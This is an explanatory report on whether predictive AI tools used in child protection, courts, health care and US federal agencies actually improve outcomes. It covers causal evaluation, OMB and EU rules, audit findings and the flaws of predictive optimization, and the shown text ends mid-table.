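# Evidence of Benefit Before AI Is Used in Consequential Decisions

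## What does it mean to show that an AI system helps?

Governments, courts, hospitals and schools use AI systems to help make consequential decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's liberty, safety, health, income, schooling or family. Many of these systems are predictive tools, software that uses past data to estimate how likely something is to happen to a person or place. The output is usually a number called a risk score. Some tools are short formulas and others use much larger models, but the question of whether they help anyone takes the same form for all of them.

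The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is one of the most studied cases. When a caller reports possible neglect of a child, a hotline worker looks up the family in county records, and software uses those records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the worker sees a "high-risk" label instead of the number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

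People who say the score helps may mean that the software runs as its designers specified, that it predicts accurately, that it changes decisions, or that it improves outcomes for children and families. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

### Four claims about one tool

For a while after its launch in August 2016, the Allegheny software did not run as specified. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a glitch in which some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that differed from those the model should have produced. Most of the errors were small. An engineer can check whether the software runs as specified by recomputing the scores, without knowing what happened to the children.

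Checking a prediction's accuracy requires knowing what happened afterwards. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of the second version, reports an "area under the curve" of about 76 percent. This means, roughly, that a randomly chosen child whom a judge later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home 76 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The developers also acknowledge that their figure for the first version, 77 to 78 percent, was too high because some siblings were in the training data and others were in the test data.

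Removal is a proxy outcome, meaning a recorded event that stands in for the outcome that matters, here abuse or neglect. Vaithianathan and colleagues chose it because true maltreatment rates are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine". They acknowledge that removal is something agencies and courts do, so the model may be predicting whom the system acts against rather than which children are in danger. As a check, they used hospital records and found that the odds of a later visit for an injury were 1.7 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. The score therefore does carry information about harm, but how much of it reflects what agencies and courts tend to do remains open. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more simply, saying that it "estimates the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

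Whether a score changes decisions depends on the people who read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny workers' screening decisions changed markedly after the launch. They also found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the glitch had made the score wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Scores seem to have had less influence in Wildeman (2026), *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, which analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

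Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, measured the Allegheny tool's effect on screening accuracy, workload, disparities between groups, and consistency between workers. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action or if another referral followed within 60 days, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if no new referral came in within 60 days. These are sensible things for an agency to track, but none of them shows whether the tool prevented injuries. In 2024, more than seven years after the launch, the Department of Human Services wrote that use of the tool had improved "decision making and outcomes", but the same document listed an evaluation of its effect on child safety among the department's future tasks.

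Researchers can directly test the claim that a system improves outcomes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in Colorado. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose cases workers assessed with access to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), another randomised evaluation, mainly reports effects on foster-care placements, services and later maltreatment referrals. These results are closer to a child's life than an accuracy figure is, but they still partly measure what agencies and callers do.

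Medicine has ranked evidence in a similar order for decades. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, use a 1991 scale that runs from technical performance through accuracy, effect on diagnosis, effect on treatment and effect on patients' health to costs and benefits for society. They applied it to 173 AI radiology products approved for sale in Europe as of March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34 percent of the products, and none above the accuracy level for another 35 percent. The remaining 31 percent had higher-level evidence, but this could be just a study comparing how radiologists read scans with and without the software. So at most 31 percent had published evidence of better health.

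### From score to outcome

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, June 2026), a Perspective article by a large group of computer scientists, statisticians and social scientists, joins these pieces into one chain. It starts with X, the recorded facts about a person, and adds five links.

| Symbol | Link in the chain | At the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The policy of using the tool, including the rules on who sees the score and what should follow | The county scores calls and sets defaults |
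| R | The risk score, which software computes from X | A number from 1 to 20 |
| Ŷ | The label, which sorts scores into categories, often at a threshold | High-risk, low-risk or neither |
| D | The decision that a person makes | Investigate or not |
| Y | The outcome | Whether the child comes to harm |

A study of accuracy compares R, or the label, with Y and leaves out D, but Raji and colleagues argue that a tool can affect Y only through D. Telling a worker that the risk is 80 percent protects no child unless somebody then does something different. A longer working paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), points out that a perfect predictor changes nothing if decision-makers ignore it, while a weak one could conceivably help by increasing oversight or encouraging consistency.

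How an AI system's output is used can affect whether the system helps. Two counties could install identical software, with one showing workers only a score and the other making an investigation the default for scores above 17. These are different interventions, and proof that one works would not automatically apply to the other.

### Benefit as a difference

Benefit is an improvement in outcomes people care about, compared with what would have happened without the tool. In the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, it is

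E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y is the outcome for one child, coded so that higher is better. For example, Y could be 1 if the child goes two years without a serious injury and 0 otherwise. Y(1) is that child's outcome if the agency uses the tool on the case, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the tool's effect on that child, which in this example can be 1, 0 or −1. E is the expectation, or average, over all the children concerned.

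For a child whose case went through the tool, Y(0) is the counterfactual, or what would have happened to that child if nobody had used it. No one can observe both Y(0) and Y(1), the outcome with the tool, for the same child. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An evaluator can instead find a group whose outcomes are a believable substitute for Y(0), most convincingly by randomly choosing which cases get the tool. The quality of an evaluation depends largely on how good that substitute is.

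One trap in the notation deserves a warning. Raji and colleagues write the same expression for the effect of a *decision*, so that Y(1) is the outcome if the worker investigates and Y(0) the outcome if the worker does not. They use Z for the tool. Investigations might do a great deal of good while the tool adds nothing, because workers would have picked the same families anyway. If the tool works only through decisions, and the decision is a plain yes or no, the two effects connect like this:

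benefit of the tool = (share of cases it adds to investigation × average effect of investigating them) − (share it removes × average effect of investigating those)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, the score leads workers to investigate 40 families they would have left alone, and to leave alone 40 they would have investigated. Investigation prevents a serious injury in 4 of the 40 added families and would have prevented one in 1 of the 40 dropped families. The tool's net benefit is three serious injuries prevented per 1,000 reports, with no more investigations than before. The other 920 families add nothing to this benefit, however accurate their scores, because the scores did not change whether workers investigated them.

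Agencies often report something much easier to compute, the change since launch. Suppose that serious injuries among children reported to a hotline number 120 in one year, 110 in the next and 100 in the year after that. The county then launches a tool and counts 90. Harm has fallen by 10 percent, and an official could truthfully announce it. But injuries were already falling by ten a year. On that trend there would have been 90 without the tool as well, so the benefit is zero. Had the count come in at 95, the official could still have announced a fall, while the best guess would be that the tool had led to five extra injuries. (It would only be a guess, since nothing in these figures guarantees that the old trend would have continued.)

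The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* warns that before-and-after designs "provide a weak estimate of the counterfactual", especially with only one measurement before and one after. In Allegheny County, for example, the share of reported children whose families the county investigated was falling before the tool arrived, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the launch halted the decline. But at about the same time, the county lowered the age below which home visits were mandatory from 7 to 4, so their estimates cover the tool "and associated policies". According to the Department of Human Services, a later evaluation by the same two researchers found a 20 percent fall in the rate at which the county opened cases after the type of referral that the tool screens. The rate fell similarly after referrals for suspected abuse, which the county must by law investigate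 whatever the score.

### Compared with what, and for whom?

The baseline for evaluating a tool is usually how the agency would decide without it. Liu and colleagues borrow the phrase "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the rules and discretion the agency would otherwise use. In Allegheny, workers searched the records and used their own judgement. According to the department, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These figures are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem, because "risk" here is defined by a predictive model, so the comparison partly assumes what it is meant to show.

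Elsewhere the natural baseline is a paper checklist, a version of which about two thirds of US states use. Researchers in California compared a predictive model with such a checklist by looking at the 7 percent of children each ranked as most at risk. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the checklist's. The model predicted foster care better, but this doesn't show whether using it would have made any child safer, or whether the money would have done more good if spent on extra investigators. Raji and colleagues urge organisations to consider such alternatives, including giving more people help or redesigning the help itself. A tool may beat one baseline and lose to another, so a claim that it helps is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

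Someone also has to choose which outcome counts as a benefit. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* defines impact evaluation as the systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why an intervention has produced its intended impacts, but the impact an agency intends may be to save time. In one Colorado study that the Allegheny department cites, a screening algorithm cut the processing time for each referral by about 5 percent. This helps the agency, but it helps children only if workers use the saved time well. In discussion groups about the Allegheny tool, which included parents, lawyers and social workers, participants objected that the money would do more good if it went to families. The interests of parents and children can also differ, since a visit that protects a child in one home can be a frightening intrusion on blameless parents in another.

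The average also hides how the benefit differs between groups. A tool that prevents three injuries per 1,000 children overall could be preventing eight per 1,000 in one half and causing two per 1,000 in the other. Evaluators check for such differences by computing E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average effect among people who share the characteristics X. Grimon and Mills used this method and found that the fall in hospital admissions was concentrated in disadvantaged groups, but they urge caution about the results for Black children, who made up only 4 percent of their sample.

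### Why safety is a separate question

A score can be correctly computed, secure and free of racial bias, but if workers ignore it, it neither helps nor harms anyone, apart from what it costs. Reviewers who look only for dangers will still approve it. Another tool could reduce injuries overall but send investigators to hundreds of innocent households or expose a county's health records to thieves, and evaluators who look only at average injuries will approve it despite those harms. Similarly, Antonissen and colleagues note that regulatory approval of medical software does not guarantee clinical effectiveness.

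The questions of whether a tool helps and whether it harms people overlap only when the harm affects the same outcome, Y, that the tool is supposed to improve. In that case, the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], already subtracts the harm, so injuries the tool causes count against injuries it prevents. It doesn't count other harms, such as lost privacy or an unfair procedure, unless the evaluator includes them in Y.

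Raji and colleagues conclude that although these systems are increasingly common in public life, evidence that they improve social outcomes is "slim or inconsistent at best". As an example of inconsistent evidence, they cite tools for spotting students at risk of dropping out, which were associated with higher graduation rates in some places and had weak or no effects in others. Slim evidence doesn't show that a tool fails, since it may work but never have been properly tested. The Colorado hotline trial is one substantial result that counts against this judgement. Later sections examine the evidence in child protection, courts and policing, schools, job centres and welfare offices, and clinics.

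## Do risk reviews ask whether a system improves outcomes?

Most do not, and one explanation is that the people who write the rules assume the systems work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that scholars, journalists and policymakers ask whether an AI system is fair, explainable or open to misuse without first asking whether it works or benefits anyone. Audits of hiring software are one of their examples. Auditors concentrate on the "four-fifths rule", which compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. They rarely check whether the software can tell good applicants from bad ones, so software that picked applicants at random would usually pass.

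Reviewers need to know whether a product works before they decide how much risk to accept, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its risks.

### How systems fail

Raji, Kumar and colleagues started from a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself caused the reported harm, and sorted them into four groups.

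*Impossible tasks* are those that no software could do. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from a person's appearance. Other tasks are impossible in practice because nobody has the right data. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" puts many predictive policing tools in this second group, since police records reflect which victims come forward and where officers patrol as well as where crime happens. The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A score built on a flawed record can still carry some information, as the hospital data from Allegheny suggested, and only a trial can show whether acting on it does any good.

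*Engineering failures* come from bad design or careless building. In 2011 Idaho tried to use a formula to set the amount of Medicaid help that people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could receive. When recipients reported sudden cuts, the state told the American Civil Liberties Union that the formula was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The designers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of data errors and built the formula on the rest. Staff who reviewed appeals believed they had no authority to question the results.

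*Deployment failures* appear only once people start using a system. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs for almost half of their facial recognition searches. *Communication failures* are false or inflated claims about what a product can do. The ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition software at its default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 percent, but it had been marketing the product with thresholds of 80 or 85 percent.

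Because the repository collects controversies, these cases cannot show what share of systems fail. They also concern a lower standard than benefit. Nearly all of them are systems that ran badly or predicted badly, which are the first two of the four claims that people make for the Allegheny score. A tool could avoid every failure on the list and still leave outcomes exactly where they were. (The paper also dismissed the fear of losing control of very capable AI as extremely premature. That judgement has aged badly, but the argument about government software does not depend on it.)

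Raji, Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that some regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, do not take performance for granted. Their criticism should therefore be checked against actual rules, and the US government's rules are detailed enough for a fair test.

### Two memos from the US budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, has written two sets of rules on agencies' use of AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected effects and risks. The assessment had to include the expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. OMB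 wanted metrics that the agency could measure after launch and that reflected good outcomes for its mission, such as shorter waits or less risk to life.

OMB then went further, writing that agencies should not use a system unless the benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. It also wrote that agencies should not use a system unless test results demonstrate that it will achieve its expected benefits.

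Both of these sentences use "should". OMB used "must" for requirements, and most of those concerned risk. An agency had to stop using a system if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and could not be reduced enough. Officials who had not helped develop the system also had to review its paperwork to ensure that its expected benefits outweighed its potential risks, but those benefits were only a forecast. After launch, agencies had to review each system at least once a year and consider whether its benefits had changed, but OMB did not require them to stop using a system if the benefit never appeared.

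OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced these rules on 3 April 2025, four months after agencies had to start following them. It applies stricter practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or similarly significant effect. It still requires an impact assessment that includes the expected benefit, "supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis". Agencies must now assess that benefit "as compared to existing agency processes".

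| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Metrics or qualitative analysis; metrics should allow measurement after launch | Metrics or qualitative analysis |
| Baseline | Alternative strategies, if the agency relies on qualitative analysis | Existing agency processes |
| Benefit against risk | Agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | A named official signs to accept the risk |
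| Testing before use | Should demonstrate that the system will achieve its benefits | Must identify expected benefits |
| Agencies must stop if | They cannot bring risks down to an acceptable level | They do not follow the required practices or cannot properly mitigate the risks |
| Pilots in real use | Same rules as other uses | Exempt, on conditions |

The newer memo is better in one respect, because it names a baseline for every high-impact use. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) describes the overall change as a move from a precautionary approach to one that weighs benefits against risks. That describes the tone fairly, but weighing benefits against risks requires an estimate of both, and the 2025 rules are very loose about benefits.

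Because the clause uses the word "expected", an agency can satisfy it by writing down before launch, in words alone, what it thinks will happen. The agency must update the assessment periodically, but OMB does not tell it to compare the forecast with the result, and has removed the 2024 language about metrics that an agency can measure after launch.

The required comparison with existing processes does not involve a comparison group either. An agency could meet the requirement by comparing this year's average processing time with last year's. As the hotline example in the previous section showed, such a comparison can make an existing trend look like a success. Neither memo's minimum practices mention random assignment or any other way of estimating what would have happened without the system.

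M-25-21 has three clauses that bear on whether an agency must stop using a tool that brings no benefit. An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. It must stop using the AI if proper risk mitigation is impossible. It must also have a plan to discontinue AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level" until the agency has taken the steps needed to comply with the memo.

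A determined official could read the third clause as treating an ineffective tool as a risk. OMB doesn't define an appropriate level, and elsewhere in the memo it counts "efficacy" among the risks of using AI and tells each agency's chief AI officer to set up ways of evaluating the effectiveness of high-impact systems. But the clause requires a plan whose end point is compliance with the memo, and an agency can comply without showing any effect on outcomes. Suppose an agency buys a tool to rank disability claims and writes that it expects waiting times to fall by a fifth, but a year later they haven't changed. If the agency has tested and monitored the tool, trained its staff and kept an appeals process open, it can keep using the tool without clearly breaking any rule.

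### Pilots and waivers

Under M-25-21, agencies can also run pilot programmes without following all the practices, provided that the pilots are limited in scale and duration and that the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should apply the practices where practicable.

There is a good case for exempting pilots, since agencies learn by trying things and a full review of every small trial would discourage that. But a pilot is also the easiest time to find out whether a tool helps, because offices or cases that have it can be compared with those that do not. OMB requires nothing in return for the exemption, not even a record of what happened to the people in the pilot. Its 2024 rules exempted only controlled testing, not real-world use, and encouraged agencies to run pilots with strong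 monitoring and evaluation.

The waiver rules have changed less. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risks to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The old and new memos state these grounds in identical words, although Langevin calls the new standard more permissive. Agencies have seldom used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* names the Department of Energy as one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the department does not class as high-impact.

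### What agencies report

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the inventory's fields, including a free-text box for a system's "expected benefits and positive outcomes." For high-impact uses that are fully deployed, it adds questions on testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safes and appeals. Most of these are multiple choice, and no field is for measured results, so the inventory can record that an agency tested a system without recording what the test found.

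Many agencies have left even these fields blank. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of OMB's data, counts 45 high-impact uses with completed pre-deployment testing, 82 with testing in progress and 318 with no answer. The last figure overstates the gap, because systems still in development or in a pilot need not answer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required risk information. A blank does not prove that an agency skipped the work, but if agencies so often omit risk information that OMB explicitly requires, they are unlikely to volunteer evidence of benefit, which OMB does not require.

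### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 of them what they had done.

Some agencies had complied, at least on paper. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which took them outside the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. It listed one high-impact system, which removes personal information from documents. NASA said that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its inventory showed the independent review as unfinished.

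Other agencies decided that systems they had classed as high-impact were not. The Department of Energy did this with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its article. Homeland Security, which uses a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify in law enforcement operations, had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But OMB had given a year's notice, and the practices resembled those that agencies had been preparing for since March 2024.

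Agencies can relabel risky uses because the high-impact label depends largely on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they fall into categories OMB presumes are. Many agencies explained that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Most uses flagged as risky in 2024 kept an equivalent label, but agencies downgraded 32, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices.

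Caseworkers often disregard risk scores, as Wildeman's transcripts showed. Under this test, an agency whose staff do so can truthfully report that the score is not the principal basis for their decisions. The tool is then exempt from the one review that might have examined its purpose.

Hiring may be the next area where AI stops being treated as high-impact. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening for federal jobs is a high-impact use. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

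### Europe and Canada

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is broader than the American memos because it binds companies as well as public bodies. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for policing, welfare, schooling and hiring, must identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and for how long the body will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the body will do if harm occurs.

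A public body can complete every item on that list without mentioning what the system is supposed to improve. Having to declare accuracy pushes developers to show that their products predict something, which partly answers Raji, Kumar and colleagues, but it doesn't push them to show that the products improve outcomes.

Canada requires impact assessments for automated systems that make administrative decisions. The process is public and gives each system a risk score, and Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) cites it as an example of more rigorous disclosure than America's. The article also calls France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 arguably the international gold standard. That law lets people request the algorithms used to automate government decisions, requires the government to tell them when a decision was automated, and lets them appeal to a human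 reviewer. These rights are valuable, and appeals could expose a bad tool by creating a record of its mistakes. But if a hotline score wrongly ranks a family as low-risk, the family will not appeal, because nobody will have contacted them.

### What auditors have found

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and performance, asked 70 government organisations directly whether their AI systems worked. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. For 35 percent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, and in some of these cases nobody had set goals in advance. For more than half of their systems, they had not weighed opportunities against risks.

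About two thirds of the 433 systems mainly support internal work, such as turning speech into text, so the 35 percent figure is not specific to consequential decisions. It probably understates the problem, because "living up to expectations" is the organisation's own verdict, which it could reach without estimating what would have happened otherwise. The share of systems with proven benefit must be smaller than the remaining 65 percent, perhaps much smaller.

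Two years before American agencies began relabelling their systems, the auditors also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. In a recent case, the US Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, and in September 2026 its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

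### Do budgets and programme evaluation already test benefit?

Defenders of the current rules can reply that risk reviews were never meant to check whether a system improves outcomes. Agencies already have to justify their spending every year, and the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 gave American agencies a framework for evaluating their programmes. A footnote in OMB's M-24-10 says that reviewing an AI system "may require a program evaluation" in some cases. M-25-21 requires an analysis of costs and expected savings, and puts programme evaluation staff on agencies' AI governance boards "when relevant". On this view, a second test inside the risk review would duplicate work and slow down agencies that are already slow. Brookings lists a risk-averse culture and burdensome procurement among the main obstacles to useful AI in government.

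The reply is right that risk reviewers need not assess benefit themselves. Evaluators are better trained to do it. But the rules would then have to send the question to evaluators, and the words "may" and "when relevant" do not require that.

Programme evaluations also tend to estimate the effect of a programme rather than the effect of the tool that selects people for it. An evaluation of a job-training scheme estimates what the training does for the people who receive it, and that effect can be large even if the tool that chose them added nothing. Similarly, investigations can help even when a hotline score doesn't. To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to compare cases handled with the tool to cases handled without it, and plan that comparison before the whole agency switches to the tool.

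Budgets show costs more readily than benefits. A finance office can see what a contract costs and perhaps how many staff hours it saves, but its accounts don't show the injuries that a tool failed to prevent. In the Dutch audit, organisations had ended 141 systems, and the organisations said 82 of these had performed as expected or better. They dropped some of them for reasons such as lacking the capacity to develop them further. They also kept running other systems without knowing how well they performed. The organisations may remember abandoned projects too kindly, but if their answers are roughly right, ordinary management did not reliably keep the systems that worked.

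Raji, Kumar and colleagues give harsher examples. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent. Indiana's governor persisted with a $1.4 billion contract to automate welfare although application denials rose by 54 percent. Both are anecdotes from a collection of failures, but they show that officials may not act on bad results even when large sums and public attention are involved.

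Even people who want governments to measure benefit can settle for weak evidence of it. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), an opinion piece from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, argues that government AI should be judged by whether people get faster, fairer and more reliable services. Its model case is Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to shorten the wait for licences in occupations such as nursing. The department issued 35 percent more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, worth an estimated $54 million in extra wages. People care about these outcomes, and most inventories leave them out. But a before-and-after comparison alone cannot show how many of the extra licences came from the AI and how many from a rise in applications or other changes at the department.

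## Why can an accurate prediction fail to improve outcomes?

Developers of predictive tools commonly advertise accuracy, which they can estimate from old records without running a trial. But an accurate score improves an outcome only if somebody acts on it, the action helps, and they would not have done the same thing without the score. A few kinds of prediction, such as hurricane forecasts, nearly always meet these conditions. Comparing hurricane forecasts with predictions about people makes it easier to see what goes wrong.

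### A case where accuracy is nearly enough

The US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts of each storm's path and strength. Afterwards, forecasters can measure how far the storm was from its predicted position. Evacuating a town doesn't change a hurricane's path, so they can check the forecast's accuracy however people responded to it. They can also score any number of models on the same storms.

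*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports forecast accuracy for 2026 up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted strength less accurately than the standard baseline, a simple forecast based on how past storms behaved. The model's developers introduced a correction in August.

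People on the coast know what to do with a better forecast. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which in effect gives people an extra day to prepare. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied every hurricane that made landfall in the United States from 2005 to 2022. They estimated that improvements in forecasting since 2007 had cut the total cost of hurricanes by 23 percent, an average of $2 billion per storm. They also found that people spend money on protection in response to forecasts, which is how a better prediction leads to less damage. (These gains came before the center began using today's AI models in its operations, in June 2025.)

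Even an accurate hurricane forecast may not help officials if it keeps changing. More than 100 people died in the 2005 evacuation of the Houston area and its aftermath as Hurricane Rita, which then struck far to the east, approached, according to CIRA's *AI Hurricane Forecasting, a new hammer in the toolbox for saving lives*. Officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours, so the Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii this September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts changed abruptly while the official forecast shifted gradually. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

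In 2015 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't change the chance of rain, so a good forecast is enough to make the decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues replied in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that few real policy problems have such an obvious response to a prediction, and that they had found none in which the best response could be chosen without studying cause and effect. That may be too strong, but predictions about people differ from weather forecasts in several important ways.

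### Where the chain breaks

The chain described earlier runs from a person's records to a score, a decision and an outcome. It can break at any point, even when the score is accurate.

An accurate prediction can fail to improve outcomes when the model predicts the wrong thing. ImpactPro, made by the health company Optum, helps decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk, but it predicts their health-care costs rather than their health. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other costs $3,000 because she lives far from a clinic and seldom sees a doctor. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient well below the first, so the programme will pass over the person who gets too little care. More data or a better algorithm would only make ImpactPro's cost predictions more accurate.

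Past decisions can also distort the records used to build a model. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting hospital readmissions that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Doctors had been more likely to put these patients in intensive care, where better treatment kept them from coming back. The prediction was accurate as long as the practice continued. If doctors had used it to decide who needed intensive care, they would have withdrawn the treatment that made it accurate. To make that decision, they needed to know how asthma patients would fare without intensive care, but the records were mostly of patients who had received it.

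Staff may also already know what the tool tells them. As in the hotline example, even an accurate score can't improve outcomes if it changes no decisions. Wang and colleagues cite a study of COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted as accurately as COMPAS did, and a formula using two facts about each defendant nearly matched the software, which had access to 137. COMPAS could still help judges if they predict less accurately than a simple formula.

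Staff may ignore a tool even when it gives them information they lack. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to programmes and largely disregarded its suggestions. Liu and colleagues also cite an outside test of a widely used model, made by the health-records company Epic, for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospital patients. Staff who see that many false alarms may stop checking alerts, including the correct ones.

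Trusting a score too much can do as much damage. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for US courts, is based on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. A judge there who assumes a "high-risk" label means the same thing as it does elsewhere will detain too many people.

Sometimes a prediction is right and staff believe it, but no useful action follows. A student may be very likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring will not change that. The action can also make things worse. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a judge who raises bail in response to a high score may help to cause the reoffending it predicted. A court might get more defendants to turn up by helping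 them get there, but it cannot learn from a score which response works.

Finally, there may not be enough help for everyone who needs it. If 15 percent of jobseekers need intensive support and an office can support 5 percent, it can help only a third of those in need, even with perfect predictions.

### Seven flaws and eight tools

Wang and colleagues group such problems into seven flaws of "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term excludes hand-written eligibility rules and software that predicts crime by area.

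| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention versus prediction | A good prediction leads to a poor decision | Higher bail can increase reoffending |
| Target-construct mismatch | The model predicts a proxy outcome | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Distribution shift | The people scored differ from those in the training data | Courts nationwide use a tool that developers built from a small sample in Ohio |
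| Limits to prediction | Social outcomes are hard to predict | Epic claimed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model; outsiders measured 0.63 |
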